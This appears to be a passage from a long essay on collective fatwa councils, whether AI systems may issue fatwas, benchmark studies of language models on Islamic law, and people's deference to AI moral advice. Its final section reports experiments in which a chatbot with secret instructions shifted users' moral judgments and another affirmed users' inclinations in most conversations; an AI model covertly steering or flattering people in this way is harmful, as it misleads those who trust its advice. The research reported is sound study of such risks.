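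### Votes, governments and missing names

The academy decided by a majority, and Grundmann infers that a small group persistently objected. Two years later, at a session on organ transplants, speakers cited a claim by the physician Muhammad al-Bar that scholars had reached a consensus on brain death. Others rejected that claim, and their reservations had grown stronger since 1986. The academy still kept its criterion.

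A majority of one council falls far short of consensus in the classical sense, as the League's council showed by disagreeing within a year. A summary of the International Institute of Islamic Thought's recent book *Collective Ijtihad* recommends collective ijtihad as a workable alternative because full consensus may be out of reach today. Collective ijtihad can replace consensus as a way of reaching rulings, but a council's resolution is still only a probable judgment.

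A fallibilist might add that many careful jurists are more likely than one to find God's ruling. That is true if they think for themselves, but less so if they have all read the same commissioned papers and nobody present can question the medical claims.

A further difficulty is that a mujtahid who has examined a question may not follow anyone against his own conclusion. An outvoted member who is a mujtahid must therefore keep acting on his own view in his personal life, although the council's resolution can stand in for his judgment in public.

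Critics also worry about who chooses the members. Sabry (2024), in *Collective Ijtihad*, lists lack of independence among the challenges facing such bodies, along with the disputed role of experts from outside Islamic law. The academy's statute promises full independence from the member states, but those states nominate most of the members and fund the budget. Its president also advises the Saudi royal court. A two-thirds vote can remove a member for publishing an opinion that weakens "the Islamic position" on the general causes of Muslims, unless he retracts it. A scholar with an unpopular view could reasonably feel threatened by such a vague rule.

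There is little sign that a government dictated the answer on brain death, since both councils are based in Saudi Arabia and they contradicted each other. Government influence is a more serious worry when a state has an interest in the outcome, as with the fatwas on taxation that al-Shatibi's contemporaries argued over.

Finally, it can be hard to say who is answerable for a joint ruling. A mufti who changes his mind must tell the person who asked him, and a marja' takes personal responsibility for his rulings. Al-Salami and several others who served the academy have since died. If a resolution turns out to rest on outdated medicine, no individual has a duty to withdraw it, although the council can pass another. Fadel's idea of trust is also hard to apply to a council, because a believer can watch one scholar's conduct over the years but can hardly do so with dozens she will never meet.

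Publishing the debates partly answers this complaint. The academy's journal prints its papers and discussions in detail, so other scholars can see who argued what. The League published only its conclusion on brain death, so outsiders have to rely on the council's name.

### Is a layperson bound by a resolution?

Grundmann describes the decisions of both bodies as non-binding recommendations, with no sanctions for ignoring them. Governments can turn these decisions into law. Several countries in the region recognised brain death after 1986. In 1995, surgeons in Saudi Arabia transplanted 274 organs from brain-dead patients, although the Mecca council's ruling would not have counted those patients as dead. In Egypt, opposition from influential jurists kept brain death out of the law. In the early 1990s, the League's English-language journal stated that Islamic countries did not accept brain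 death, medically or legally.

The academy's 2006 resolution goes further on conscience, saying that a fatwa is not legally binding but is "religiously binding once the proof is established for its validity". It does not say to whom the proof must be established. If it means the layperson, she must judge the reasons for herself, a demand that most jurists rejected. If it means scholars, both councils presumably thought that they had met this condition.

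The resolution asks other muftis and fatwa committees only to take the academies' rulings into consideration, which suggests that they may still disagree with those rulings. It also warns that fatwas in the media usually suit only the person who asked. A layperson who reads a resolution online may therefore need a mufti to tell her whether it covers her case, and she then relies on him as well as the council.

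Al-Ghazali's rule for conflicting muftis can be extended to conflicting councils, although a layperson may struggle to tell which council is more learned. A Twelver has less to decide because she follows her marja', and a council's resolution affects her only if he adopts it.

The family at the father's bedside can postpone part of the choice, because both councils allow the doctors to turn off the ventilator once specialists have confirmed that the brain has stopped for good. If the family wants to donate his heart while it is still beating, they have to decide which council to follow. If the son's heirs and the father's heirs quarrel over the estate, they will need a judge, because neither resolution will settle the dispute.

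## May an AI system issue a fatwa?

The family at the hospital bedside might also ask ChatGPT which council to follow and get an answer in seconds. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to write plausible replies. Fatwa bodies in Egypt, Jordan and Iraqi Kurdistan have told believers not to treat such replies as fatwas, though none forbids AI altogether.

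Some objections to AI fatwas concern ability. A chatbot may invent a source, for example, or have no information about the questioner's situation. A better system could overcome these problems. Other objections concern standing: a machine has no religious duties, intentions or probity, and it would not gain them by answering more accurately. Many of the texts that raise these objections include both kinds, so it matters which kind supports the conclusion.

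### Cairo's rulings

*Using AI applications to obtain fatwas* is the reply of Egypt's Dar al-Ifta to a question from someone who often turned to AI applications for rulings. According to the Arabic original, it is fatwa 8784, dated 22 September 2025, by the Grand Mufti, Nazir 'Ayyad. He rules that nobody may rely on AI applications to obtain a fatwa, though he considers AI permissible in principle because, according to the Qur'an, God has placed everything in the heavens and the earth at people's service.

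'Ayyad cites Ibn al-Salah's list of requirements for a mufti, which include being a legally accountable Muslim, honest and upright. People may not rely on anyone who lacks these qualities, even a mujtahid. These requirements would permanently exclude machines, but 'Ayyad does not base his conclusion on them. He argues that AI answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings, and that the applications have no sound method for producing them and cannot assess the information they start from. He concludes that "no current applications match the human flexibility" of a trained mufti.

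The fatwa therefore depends on AI's ability, and the word "current" leaves room for a different ruling later. 'Ayyad also quotes al-Qarafi's principle that a ruling based on custom changes when the custom does. A ruling based on the weaknesses of software in 2025 seems to need review for a similar reason.

Aaj TV's *Egypt's Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (2026) reports that the office later forbade relying "independently or entirely" on AI to interpret the Qur'an, because of the risk of conjecture and misrepresentation. That wording seems to let a reader use AI alongside a scholar's commentary. In Ata's report, *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?*, 'Ayyad adds that only people with the recognised tools of interpretation should interpret the text.

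In July 2026 Mustafa Abd al-Karim, an adviser to the Mufti, said on Egyptian television that people should not trust non-specialists with their religion, just as they do not trust non-doctors with their bodies. According to the news site Vetogate, he also complained that specialists have not fully reviewed the data behind AI systems. The comparison with medicine supports expert review more than it supports keeping machines out, since doctors use machines too.

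'Ayyad raises the question of standing more directly in an article for parents, *Resolving Family Issues*. He writes that AI "does not bear the responsibility of a mufti" and has no religious accountability for what it tells people. He worries about a husband or wife who reads that a divorce has taken effect and acts on it at once. Even so, he does not think a teenager is necessarily wrong to ask AI about religion, since it can help her find texts, learn basic concepts and work out what to ask a scholar.

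### Other Sunni positions

Jordan's General Iftaa Department has also issued a fatwa against relying on AI. According to Watana News, the department's objections concern what the programs are able to do. They gather material from fatwa websites without carefully separating sound from unsound, and they sometimes give inaccurate references. They also cannot grasp a person's circumstances, which a mufti learns by asking. The fatwa still allows specialists to consult AI as an aid.

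The department's website also carries a researcher's article, *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas* (al-Sharif, 2026), which is not a ruling. Al-Sharif concludes that AI is not a mufti and that nobody may attribute a fatwa to it. A mufti may use it to collect opinions, index evidence or search old fatwas, provided he checks the results and tells the questioner that the fatwa comes from human ijtihad. He should avoid using it on major new questions, except to understand the facts. This is sensible, because on a new question he has no earlier rulings to check the output against.

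Al-Sharif raises both kinds of objection. He requires a mufti to be a pious Muslim with legal capacity, which no machine can be. He also says that AI cannot tell stronger opinions from weaker ones, though that might change.

In October 2026 the Supreme Fatwa Council of the Kurdistan Region of Iraq ruled out seeking fatwas from ChatGPT. Alsumaria reports that council member Hasan Pishdari warned of answers that lack reliable sources or credit a ruling to a source that does not contain it. He allowed people to use an answer that cites reliable sources if they check the text and the reasoning in the original.

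Suppose a chatbot tells an asthmatic that Egypt's Dar al-Ifta permits her inhaler, and links to the fatwa so she can read it herself. She is then following Dar al-Ifta's muftis, and the chatbot has only helped her find their ruling. If Pishdari also wants her to judge whether the reasoning is sound, he is asking for more than most jurists required of a layperson.

A Turkish association of scholars, İttihadul Ulema, uses both kinds of objection. Yeni Akit's *"Dijital müftü" fitnesine dikkat* reports the association's view that nobody may accept AI as a mufti, partly because no scholar has vetted the data. The newspaper also lists sincerity, piety and probity among the qualities a mufti must have and AI lacks, an objection that would apply equally to a system that never made a mistake.

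The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists based in Jeddah, has not ruled on AI fatwas. At its Doha session in May 2025, it passed *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which permits developing and using AI on six conditions. Among other things, AI must have a lawful purpose, protect people's information and rights, and be honest, documented and transparent in use. A chatbot that invents hadiths would presumably fail the last of these. The Academy also recommended studying whether the law could grant AI legal personality.

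### The discussion in Qom

A Twelver layperson's first concern is whether a chatbot reports her marja's rulings correctly. A chatbot that does so serves much the same purpose as his printed manual. But if it confuses al-Sistani's ruling on mist inhalers with al-Najafy's, she may use an inhaler that breaks her fast under her own marja's ruling.

Takhshid separates these routine questions from new ones that require ijtihad. She divides ijtihad into three steps: studying the sources, deriving a ruling from them by the principles of interpretation, and fitting the ruling to present circumstances. She thinks a language model could in principle carry out all three. She adds that a mujtahid's answer, like a model's, is only probable. The similarity is limited, because a mujtahid has weighed the alternatives and judged one more likely, whereas a model can produce an answer without anyone having made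 that judgment.

One of the Qom scholars she quotes, the director of the seminary's association for legal theory, said in 2024 that AI could not yet derive rulings but might soon be able to. He left open whether it would then count as a mujtahid. Until then, he thought jurists could use it to investigate the sources, much as they rely on the study of hadith narrators. Al-Ghazali let a mujtahid rely on hadith experts only after the mujtahid had satisfied himself about their standards. This is difficult with a language model because its standards are not written down anywhere.

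Several maraji' have encouraged seminaries to use AI. Nouri Hamadani warned believers that they would face serious difficulties later if they adopted it slowly. Makarem Shirazi, in a message printed by Mehr News, wanted religious scholars to supervise the collection and filtering of the material, since this knowledge came to believers through the Prophet's family. According to a later Mehr News report, Ja'far Sobhani told visitors from al-Fayyad's household that AI needs careful legal study and that he hoped Najaf would take the lead with special courses on new questions. None of the three statements settles whether a believer may act on an AI answer.

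Ahmad Vaezi, a seminary teacher, says that AI cannot replace the scholar. According to IRIB News, his reason is that chatbots are designed to produce believable text, which may not be true, and that they sometimes cite works that do not exist. He accepts them to some extent for research, teaching and general information about Islam. His objection is about AI's ability, though he seems to expect it to hold permanently.

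Takhshid herself doubts that AI could replace the maraji', even if it learned to perform ijtihad. She doubts that a language model in 1891 would have told Iranians to give up tobacco, because the fatwa depended on a sense of the political moment. She also argues that people would not have obeyed the model, since they followed Mirza Shirazi because they trusted him. Her argument is convincing for a national boycott, but answering an asthmatic's question about her inhaler does not require a leader whom the public will follow.

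### What could a better system fix?

Developers can do much to prevent invented sources by limiting a system to reviewed fatwas and having it display the full text of each one. Such a system, however, can answer only questions that a mufti has already answered. Alternatively, a chatbot could follow al-Nawawi's rule for doubtful copies of law books and report what it found and where, without calling it a fatwa.

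Accounting for the questioner's circumstances is a harder problem. The Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo gives the example of two men who asked the Prophet whether they could kiss their wives while fasting. He allowed one, who was old, and forbade the other, who was young. A chatbot that considered only the wording of the question would give both men the same answer.

An AI system could ask the user's age, though, as a mufti would have to over the telephone. It could not judge from a man's appearance that he wanted to kill someone, as Ibn 'Abbas did, but neither can a mufti who answers by email. Cairo's ruling on inhalers was a reply to two short written sentences. This objection therefore counts against much of what fatwa offices already do.

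Believers also seem inconsistent about whether a fatwa must be tailored to the person who asks. Tsourlaki (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence on Sunni Islam's Fatwa Issuance in Dubai and Egypt*, surveyed 55 English-speaking Sunnis on Facebook before ChatGPT existed. Nearly all of those who explained their views on computer-made fatwas stressed the complexity of each person's situation. Yet more than half of the 55 searched online collections for suitable fatwas that a mufti had written for somebody else. The sample is too small and self-selected to represent Muslims in general.

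The ability to weigh opinions may be the most important one. If al-Sharif is right that AI lacks it, AI belongs in Ibn Rushd's lowest group of jurists, whom he barred from giving fatwas. A system that learned to weigh opinions would rank higher, and researchers can test whether a system can do this.

Prothom Alo also complains that chatbots never hesitate, while Malik was admired for saying "I don't know". But Pimentel found in *Chat GPMufti* that ChatGPT declined to issue fatwas at all, saying this required religious and legal expertise. Al-Ghazali, however, wanted a jurist to recognise which particular questions he could not answer, rather than refuse every question.

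### Does it matter that no person gave the answer?

Prothom Alo's argument about standing is based on a hadith that the sin of a fatwa given without knowledge falls on whoever gave it. A mufti can bear that sin because God holds him responsible for his actions, but a chatbot cannot. The newspaper adds that nobody has clearly settled who is to blame if a wrong answer breaks up a marriage.

Hamid Shahriari, an Iranian cleric who heads a body for bringing the Islamic schools closer together, has studied the conditions for muftis and judges. According to IRIB News's summary, he argues that sanity, adulthood, probity and ijtihad are means of removing obstacles and ensuring a correct ruling. If so, other safeguards might in theory serve the same purpose, and the objection that an AI system lacks the standing to issue a fatwa would become an objection about its ability.

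Classical law gives this reading some support. Al-Ghazali let a sinful mujtahid act on his own ijtihad, so probity was required to protect other people, who could not check his work. A machine has no wish to please a patron or help a friend, so it might seem not to need probity.

But the people who build it may have such wishes. Al-Azhar's fatwa centre in Cairo announced an AI system in 2020. An employee told Tsourlaki that muftis would replace "deviating" fatwas in its database with corrective ones, leaving "no space for wrong ideology". Some of her survey respondents wanted to know whose theology would go into such a system. A layperson would still have to judge the honesty of the people behind the system, and laypeople know even less about a company or a government department than about their local mufti.

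Shahriari's reading also leaves open whether a believer may act on an accurate answer that no jurist has given. Takhshid asks whether such an answer would have *hujjiyya*, the authority that makes a ruling binding on a follower. Al-Amidi's arguments for taqlid all refer to people, namely the "people of remembrance", the Companions, and upright witnesses in court. Jurists would need a further argument to permit taqlid of a machine.

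The director in Qom says one could argue, at first glance, that if AI simply locates the correct ruling, following it is following the law. Someone who uses a compass to find Mecca reasons in much the same way, and the compass doesn't need probity. This argument works best for fallibilists, such as the Twelvers.

It fails for an infallibilist like al-Ghazali, who holds that no ruling exists until a mujtahid reaches a conclusion. If a language model is not a mujtahid and holds no opinions, its answer to a new question has no existing ruling to match. This would be a deeper reason for excluding AI than any given in Cairo or Amman, but most Sunni scholars were probably not infallibilists.

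Legal responsibility is easier to arrange. If a legal system treated AI as a legal person or held its makers liable, a merchant who poured away his vinegar on a chatbot's advice might recover his money. Shahriari already assigns liability for technical errors in digital contracts to the designer, programmer or user at fault. These arrangements would not make a machine answerable to God, which is the responsibility 'Ayyad has in mind.

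### What institutions have built

The most ambitious public experiment was Virtual Ifta, which Dubai's Islamic affairs department launched in October 2019 as the world's first AI fatwa service. It worked in English and Arabic and covered only prayer, purity, worship and the obligatory alms. As a user typed, it offered stored questions with similar wording. The user picked the closest one and received a fatwa the department had already recorded, after a warning that errors were always possible.

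The objection about standing hardly applies to this system, because every answer was based on a mufti's fatwa. The risk was that the user would pick the wrong question. For example, an asthmatic who uses a nebuliser might choose a question about inhalers and receive a ruling that did not cover her device.

The department had closed Virtual Ifta by March 2022. Tsourlaki found no official explanation and suspected that few people had used it. Pimentel links the closure to the government's shift towards business uses of AI. Al-Azhar's version was still not working in March 2022. Its staff had planned to answer users from a database of approved fatwas, then have a mufti contact each user to check that the answer suited their case.

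More recent projects keep muftis involved from the start. The Egyptian Gazette's *GFI study proposes ethical guidelines for AI use in fatwa issuance* (2025) reports that Egypt's Dar al-Ifta prepared in August 2025 for an international conference in Cairo on "The Making of the Competent Mufti in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", and that its research arm published a study of ethical frameworks beforehand. The conference theme implies that muftis will remain but must learn new skills. In *E-Fatwa in the AI Age*, the office describes its FatwaPro service for Muslim minorities and presents AI as a way to revitalise the mufti's role. *Fatwā and AI*, an academic literature review, similarly recommends a partnership between AI and human judgment.

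This arrangement answers the objection from standing only if the mufti examines the question himself. 'Ayyad told an online forum of fatwa institutions that technology cannot relieve a mufti of this responsibility, El Balad reports. Examining each question takes time, and al-Azhar's centre received more than 1,850 requests a day in 2019. A busy mufti who approves AI drafts without checking their evidence is practising taqlid of the machine, even though the questioner believes she is following him.

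## How well do language models answer questions of Islamic law?

Many muftis who object to AI fatwas do so because chatbots make mistakes. Researchers have begun to measure how many mistakes chatbots make, mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers. Benchmarks give some idea of how much checking a mufti would have to do before relying on a machine's draft, but they cannot settle whether a machine may give a fatwa.

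### One question and its marks

*Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) introduces FiqhQA, a benchmark built from a Kuwaiti encyclopedia of the four Sunni schools. Its 120 questions, mostly about worship, each appear in both Arabic and English with a separate answer for every school, which makes 960 question-and-answer pairs.

One question is about the ruling on a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere. The Prophet held such a prayer for the Najashi, the ruler of Abyssinia. Abu Hanifa and Malik thought this was a privilege of the Prophet's and that the law does not prescribe the prayer for anyone else. Al-Shafi'i and Ibn Hanbal thought the law does prescribe it for others, because two sound hadiths support it and nobody has shown that it was the Prophet's privilege.

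The researchers tell the model which school to answer for. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then compares the answer with a reference answer and gives it three points if the two mean the same thing, two if they partly agree, and one if they conflict. An answer stating that the law prescribes the prayer gets three points for the Shafi'i school but one for the Maliki school. An answer may get only two points if it adds correct information that the question didn't call for.

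Atif and colleagues tested six models. GPT-4o was the most accurate in English, with 46 per cent of its answers fully correct and 17 per cent wrong. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash got 41 per cent fully correct, and Fanar, a model built for Arabic and English, got 37 per cent. The weakest, Aya Expanse, got 15 per cent.

All six models gave fewer fully correct answers in Arabic. GPT-4o fell to 28 per cent, tying with Fanar. This surprised the researchers, who had written the questions in Arabic first. But GPT-4o's share of wrong answers rose only to 19 per cent, so most of the answers that lost points were still partly right. Human markers also agreed less often in Arabic. The models may therefore answer better in Arabic than the drop suggests.

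GPT-4o did much better on Hanafi questions (56 per cent) than on Maliki ones (37 per cent). The researchers suspect that more Hanafi material is available online. They also knew the Hanafi school best and corrected several entries themselves, so the Hanafi reference answers may be more accurate.

### Lists are harder than reasons

Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) wrote the 718 questions in *IslamicLegalBench* from 38 law books of seven schools, including Twelver and Zaydi works. They tested nine models in English between mid and late 2025, without letting them search for anything. When each question came with a few worked examples, GPT-5 did best, with 67.7 per cent correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 65.6, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, came last with 31.0.

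These totals are a rough measure, partly because each of the thirteen question types counts equally, although one has 267 questions and another has five. The worked examples raised GPT-5's total by 2.2 points, but the total would have fallen without the five-question type, where GPT-5 went from one right answer to three. The 267 questions ask whether a named book discusses a given topic. Llama 3.1 8B got 98 per cent of these right when given examples, more than GPT-5, which suggests that a model can do well by nearly always answering yes.

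The models were better at giving the reason behind a ruling than at recalling lists. On questions that asked for a list, such as the conditions of a valid contract, the best model with worked examples got 47 per cent right and the worst 9 per cent. On questions about reasons, scores ranged from 35 to 78 per cent. Elmahjub and colleagues explain that a model can construct a reason from general principles but has to recall a list exactly.

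Two questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the same Hanafi handbook illustrate this. The first asked for Abu Hanifa's conditions for the salam contract, in which a buyer pays now for goods to be delivered later. The model gave some of the conditions in the reference answer but added that the goods must be available and that the parties must name a place of delivery. The grader counted both additions as inventions. The second question asked why people may not normally sell one debt for another, and the model explained this correctly.

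Al-Ghazali let a mujtahid look up what he could not remember, and a chatbot with access to the right books might do better on lists too, though it would probably still make mistakes. Elmahjub and colleagues cite a test in which American legal research tools that searched legal databases still gave false information in 17 to 33 per cent of their answers.

In the Islamic test, the researchers found hallucination in 19 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers, the lowest rate, and in 59 per cent of those from OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, as well as partly correct answers with invented details, so the rates do not measure how often a chatbot makes up a hadith.

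### Questions that contain a mistake

The same study included 51 questions with a false premise, which a good answer points out. One question describes *Bada'i' al-sana'i'*, a Hanafi book, as a major Maliki work and asks how its arrangement reflects Maliki methods.

With worked examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted four of the 51 false premises, GPT-5 accepted nine, and GPT-OSS-120B 44. Five of the nine models accepted more than 40 per cent, according to the paper's detailed figures, though its abstract gives the number as six. The examples seem to have made the models slightly more likely to accept false premises, with the average rate rising from 37 per cent without them to 41 per cent with them.

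Muftis often get questions that rest on a mistake. Someone who wrongly believes that her marja' forbids using any inhaler while fasting may ask only how to make up her fasts. But 45 of the 51 mistakes in the test concern a book's author, school or date, and only six concern legal conditions. The test shows that some models accept a questioner's mistake about books, but it is weak evidence of whether they would correct a mistake about the law.

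### Declining to answer

Atif and colleagues also tested whether models would decline to answer when unsure. On a tenth of their questions, 48 in each language, they told the model to say "I don't know" if it had the slightest doubt and warned that it would go to jail for a mistake. A stricter version added that the user would be imprisoned and fined. The researchers counted refusals separately from right and wrong answers.

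In Arabic, under the milder warning, Gemini declined 90 per cent of the questions, as Malik is said to have done, and got 1 per cent wrong. Under the stricter warning, Fanar declined 84 per cent, while GPT-4o declined 38 per cent and got 30 per cent wrong.

The researchers conclude that Gemini and Fanar are better at abstaining, but this is true mainly in Arabic. In English, under the milder warning, Gemini declined only 20 per cent of questions and got 40 per cent wrong. GPT-4o declined none and got about 45 per cent wrong. Fanar declined 25 per cent under the milder warning but only 4 per cent under the stricter one, which was meant to make models decline more often.

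A refusal helps a layperson if the model would otherwise have answered wrongly. Gemini answered only about five of the Arabic questions, too few to show that it was selecting the ones it could answer correctly. It was less accurate in Arabic than in English, but the gap was far too small to explain why it declined more than four times as often in Arabic. Its refusals seem to have depended at least as much on the language of the question as on whether it could answer correctly.

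The models in Elmahjub and colleagues' study, most of them newer, rarely declined to answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined most often, 3.7 per cent of the time, mainly when asked which other jurists an author cites.

In *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026) asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. On average, every model was overconfident. When working from memory, GPT-5.1 was the best at assigning higher confidence to its better answers, but its average confidence was about 25 points too high. A user could treat low confidence from GPT-5.1 as a reason to ask a mufti, but high confidence is not a good reason to skip asking one.

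### Systems built for Islamic use

This third benchmark, IslamicTurathBench, has 3,465 questions in Arabic from 35 works. Law and legal theory are two of its seven fields, and the others include theology and the Prophet's biography, so its overall scores are not for law alone. The researchers tested ten systems between 11 December 2025 and 3 March 2026. Two of them, Fanar-Sadiq and Islamic-RAG, are built for Islamic questions and search for texts before they answer. The table compares their scores with those of the four general models, on a scale of 0 to 100.

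| System | Overall | Multiple choice | Open question with a source passage | Open question without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9 | 94.6 | 92.3 | 79.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 82.6 | 85.2 | 94.2 | 68.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.6 | 81.0 | 92.6 | 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.5 | 79.8 | 91.5 | 58.3 |
| Fanar-Sadiq | 74.6 | 83.1 | 79.9 | 61.7 |
| Islamic-RAG | 74.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 | 59.5 |

The Islamic systems did not outperform the general models overall. They scored below the two DeepSeek models only on questions that came with a passage to read, and a layperson asking about her fast usually has no such passage. On the other two formats, they scored slightly above DeepSeek but well below Gemini.

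In *IslamicMMLU*, Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues (2026) report similar results for law alone. Between December 2025 and March 2026, they gave 26 models 3,200 multiple-choice questions in Arabic on the law of the four Sunni schools. Gemini 3 Flash got 89.1 per cent right, GPT-5.2 got 85.9 and Fanar-Sadiq got 77.4. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, got 45.2, and random guessing would give 25.

Specialisation seems to help. Fanar-C-2-27B, a general Arabic model from the same family as Fanar-Sadiq, scored only 59.5 per cent on these questions. But a search system built around a weaker model may still score lower than a stronger model that answers from memory.

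None of the four studies compared models with practising muftis. The closest comparison is with three professors of Islamic studies, who answered 148 of Gaben and colleagues' questions without consulting books. They scored 75.4 overall, against 90.0 for Gemini 3 Pro and 81.8 for GPT-5.1 on the same questions. On open questions without a passage, the professors scored 74.8, close to Gemini's 77.1 and ahead of GPT-5.1's 66.7. Each professor had to answer in all seven fields, including those outside their speciality, whereas a practising mufti could consult his books and refer questions he could not answer to a colleague.

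AI models also helped to write and mark some of these tests. GPT-4o drafted FiqhQA's questions and answers from the encyclopedia, marked the results and came first. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted questions for IslamicTurathBench, Gemini models did part of the marking, and Gemini 3 Pro came first. People checked the questions in both cases, but a model may still score higher when the marker is from its own family. This can't explain all of Gemini's lead, because Gemini also came first in IslamicMMLU, where OpenAI's models produced the law questions and marking is automatic.

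### When several answers are right

Most tests deal with disagreement between jurists by naming a school or a book in the question. This makes it possible to mark the answers, but it also does part of the mufti's work for the model. Someone who asks whether her inhaler breaks her fast may not say which school she follows, or may not have one.

A single reference answer can also be too narrow within one school. In one false-premise question about the salam contract, the premise is that Abu Hanifa required eight conditions. The reference answer gives six, then adds that the seller must receive the price before the parties separate and that neither party may dispose of what he is owed before taking possession of it. A model that counted these as conditions too would get eight, and the marker would treat that as an error.

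Abdelaal and colleagues used the disagreement between schools to test whether models favour one of them. They wrote 800 more questions that do not mention a school, each with four options that are all correct, one for each school. Gemini 3 Flash chose the schools almost equally often, while GPT-5.1 chose the Hanbali answer 35.6 per cent of the time. After correcting for the number of models tested, the researchers found a statistically significant preference only in Claude Opus 4.5.

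The researchers treat an even spread of answers across schools as the absence of bias, since a Maliki who gets a Hanbali answer may adopt a ruling that his own school rejects. But an even spread may not be what a believer needs. A Maliki mufti would always give the Maliki answer, so his questioners would at least get rulings that are consistent with each other. A chatbot that switches schools between questions could leave a user praying in a way that no school accepts, which al-Qarafi warned about. The chatbot would do better to ask which school the user follows or say which school its answer comes from.

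### From a ruling to a person

A multiple-choice question tests whether a model recognises a ruling. Abdelaal and colleagues point out that a model that picks the right option might not have produced the answer without seeing the options. The benchmarks also hardly test whether a model can apply a ruling to someone's circumstances. Atif and colleagues deliberately tested the schools' general rulings and left out fatwas, which depend on the case.

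IslamicLegalBench has twelve questions that require a model to apply a rule to new facts. In one, the model must apply the rule against selling what one does not own to a car that the seller plans to buy next week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got ten of the twelve right without worked examples and seven with them. Twelve questions are too few to show much about a model's ability, and each already supplies the relevant facts.

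Most of the other questions test whether a model can do the work of Ibn al-Salah's lowest grade of mufti, who reports his school's doctrine. Even that mufti had to notice when a case did not match the books. A model could know every school's rule on substances that enter the body during a fast and still tell an asthmatic that her "inhaler" is fine, without learning that the device is actually a nebuliser. To test for this, researchers would have to leave a necessary fact out of the question and see whether the model asks for it.

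The scores also go out of date quickly, and all the models in these studies are older than the strongest systems of autumn 2026. On Abdelaal and colleagues' law questions, GPT-4 got 67.4 per cent, GPT-4o 78.5 and GPT-5.2 85.9. Newer models do not always do better, since Claude Opus 4.5 got 72.7 per cent and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 81.1. Today's best systems can probably recall more law than these figures suggest, but higher scores on the same tests would not show whether they are also better at asking about a person's circumstances.

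## What do these rules suggest for deferring to AI moral advice?

Non-Muslims, including people with no religion, also ask chatbots moral questions. Suppose a care worker on a night shift notices that a colleague has signed for checks on residents that he does not seem to have made. He is her friend and has a sick child at home. She asks a chatbot whether to report him.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, describes users who repeatedly sought an AI's permission for choices about money, dating and work, accepted its moral descriptions of their behaviour, and often adopted its prescriptions as their own standards. The juristic rules set out when a believer may rely on a scholar in this way and when she must stop, so we can ask what they would require of the care worker and her chatbot.

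### How much does AI advice change people's minds?

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) mentions two reasons to expect AI moral advice to have little effect: people judge moral questions largely by intuition, so argument without emotion often fails to move them, and many distrust advice from an algorithm.

A chatbot can nevertheless change people's moral judgments when it tries to. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change the rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided the moral question. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell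 from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. It argued for strictness with only 26 of the people who returned after two weeks. In those cases the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. Ratings of the four cases discussed with the other chatbot hardly changed.

The sample is small, and the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale. Extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people answer a second time. The researchers say their checks rule out this explanation, but the result would be more convincing if the chatbot had also pushed some people towards the extremes.

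Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot that had not been instructed to persuade in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. About a quarter of the 572 participants acted as advisers, and the rest decided how to divide a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who first talked to ChatGPT-5.5 gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to another person and £30.40 for those who talked to nobody. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

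The chatbot affirmed what the user was inclined to do in 87 per cent of conversations, against 47 per cent for human advisers, and it never challenged anyone outright. The amounts it suggested averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Yet when the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. The conversations seem to have changed the chatbot's advice more than they changed what users donated.

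People may defer more to an AI's moral advice when it gives reasons. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people in Russia eighteen moral dilemmas. A control group answered alone. The others first heard answers from a group of actors on a video call, a supposed AI that gave only verdicts, or a supposed AI that added a sentence or two of justification. Both "AIs" were recordings. For twelve of the dilemmas, the answers they heard went against what most people in Russia consider right. On an index where a lower number means closer agreement with these answers, people scored 1.56 after bare AI verdicts, 1.23 after AI verdicts with reasons, and 1.12 after the human group. The last two scores did not differ reliably.

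People who heard the human group agreed aloud and then wrote down something else in 56 per cent of answers. This happened in only 2.6 per cent of answers after the AI gave reasons, which suggests that the AI had persuaded people and not just embarrassed them. A short justification made people more willing to accept answers that the researchers had chosen because most people would reject them. This supports al-Khatib al-Baghdadi's doubts about giving laypeople proofs.

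### What the rules would require

The jurists made their rules for human scholars. Each requirement below is an inference from one of those rules, not a requirement that a jurist stated.

Al-Ghazali held that a scholar could qualify in inheritance law without mastering the rest of the law. The care worker similarly needs to know several separate things: the law and the care home's procedures on reporting, how dangerous a missed check is, and how to weigh her friend's livelihood against the residents' safety. An AI system might be reliable on the first two and poor at the third. Its developer should therefore publish test results for each subject, and she should rely on the system only where the results are good.

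The developer's own word that its system is reliable is weak evidence, like a mufti's claim to be qualified. An employment lawyer or a care regulator could instead mark a sample of the system's answers. The care worker's impression of the chatbot is no substitute for that check. Maier and colleagues found that participants considered the AI more trustworthy than human advisers, and considered advisers who agreed with them less manipulative. In Teng and colleagues' experiment, participants liked the chatbot that was steering them about as much as the neutral one.

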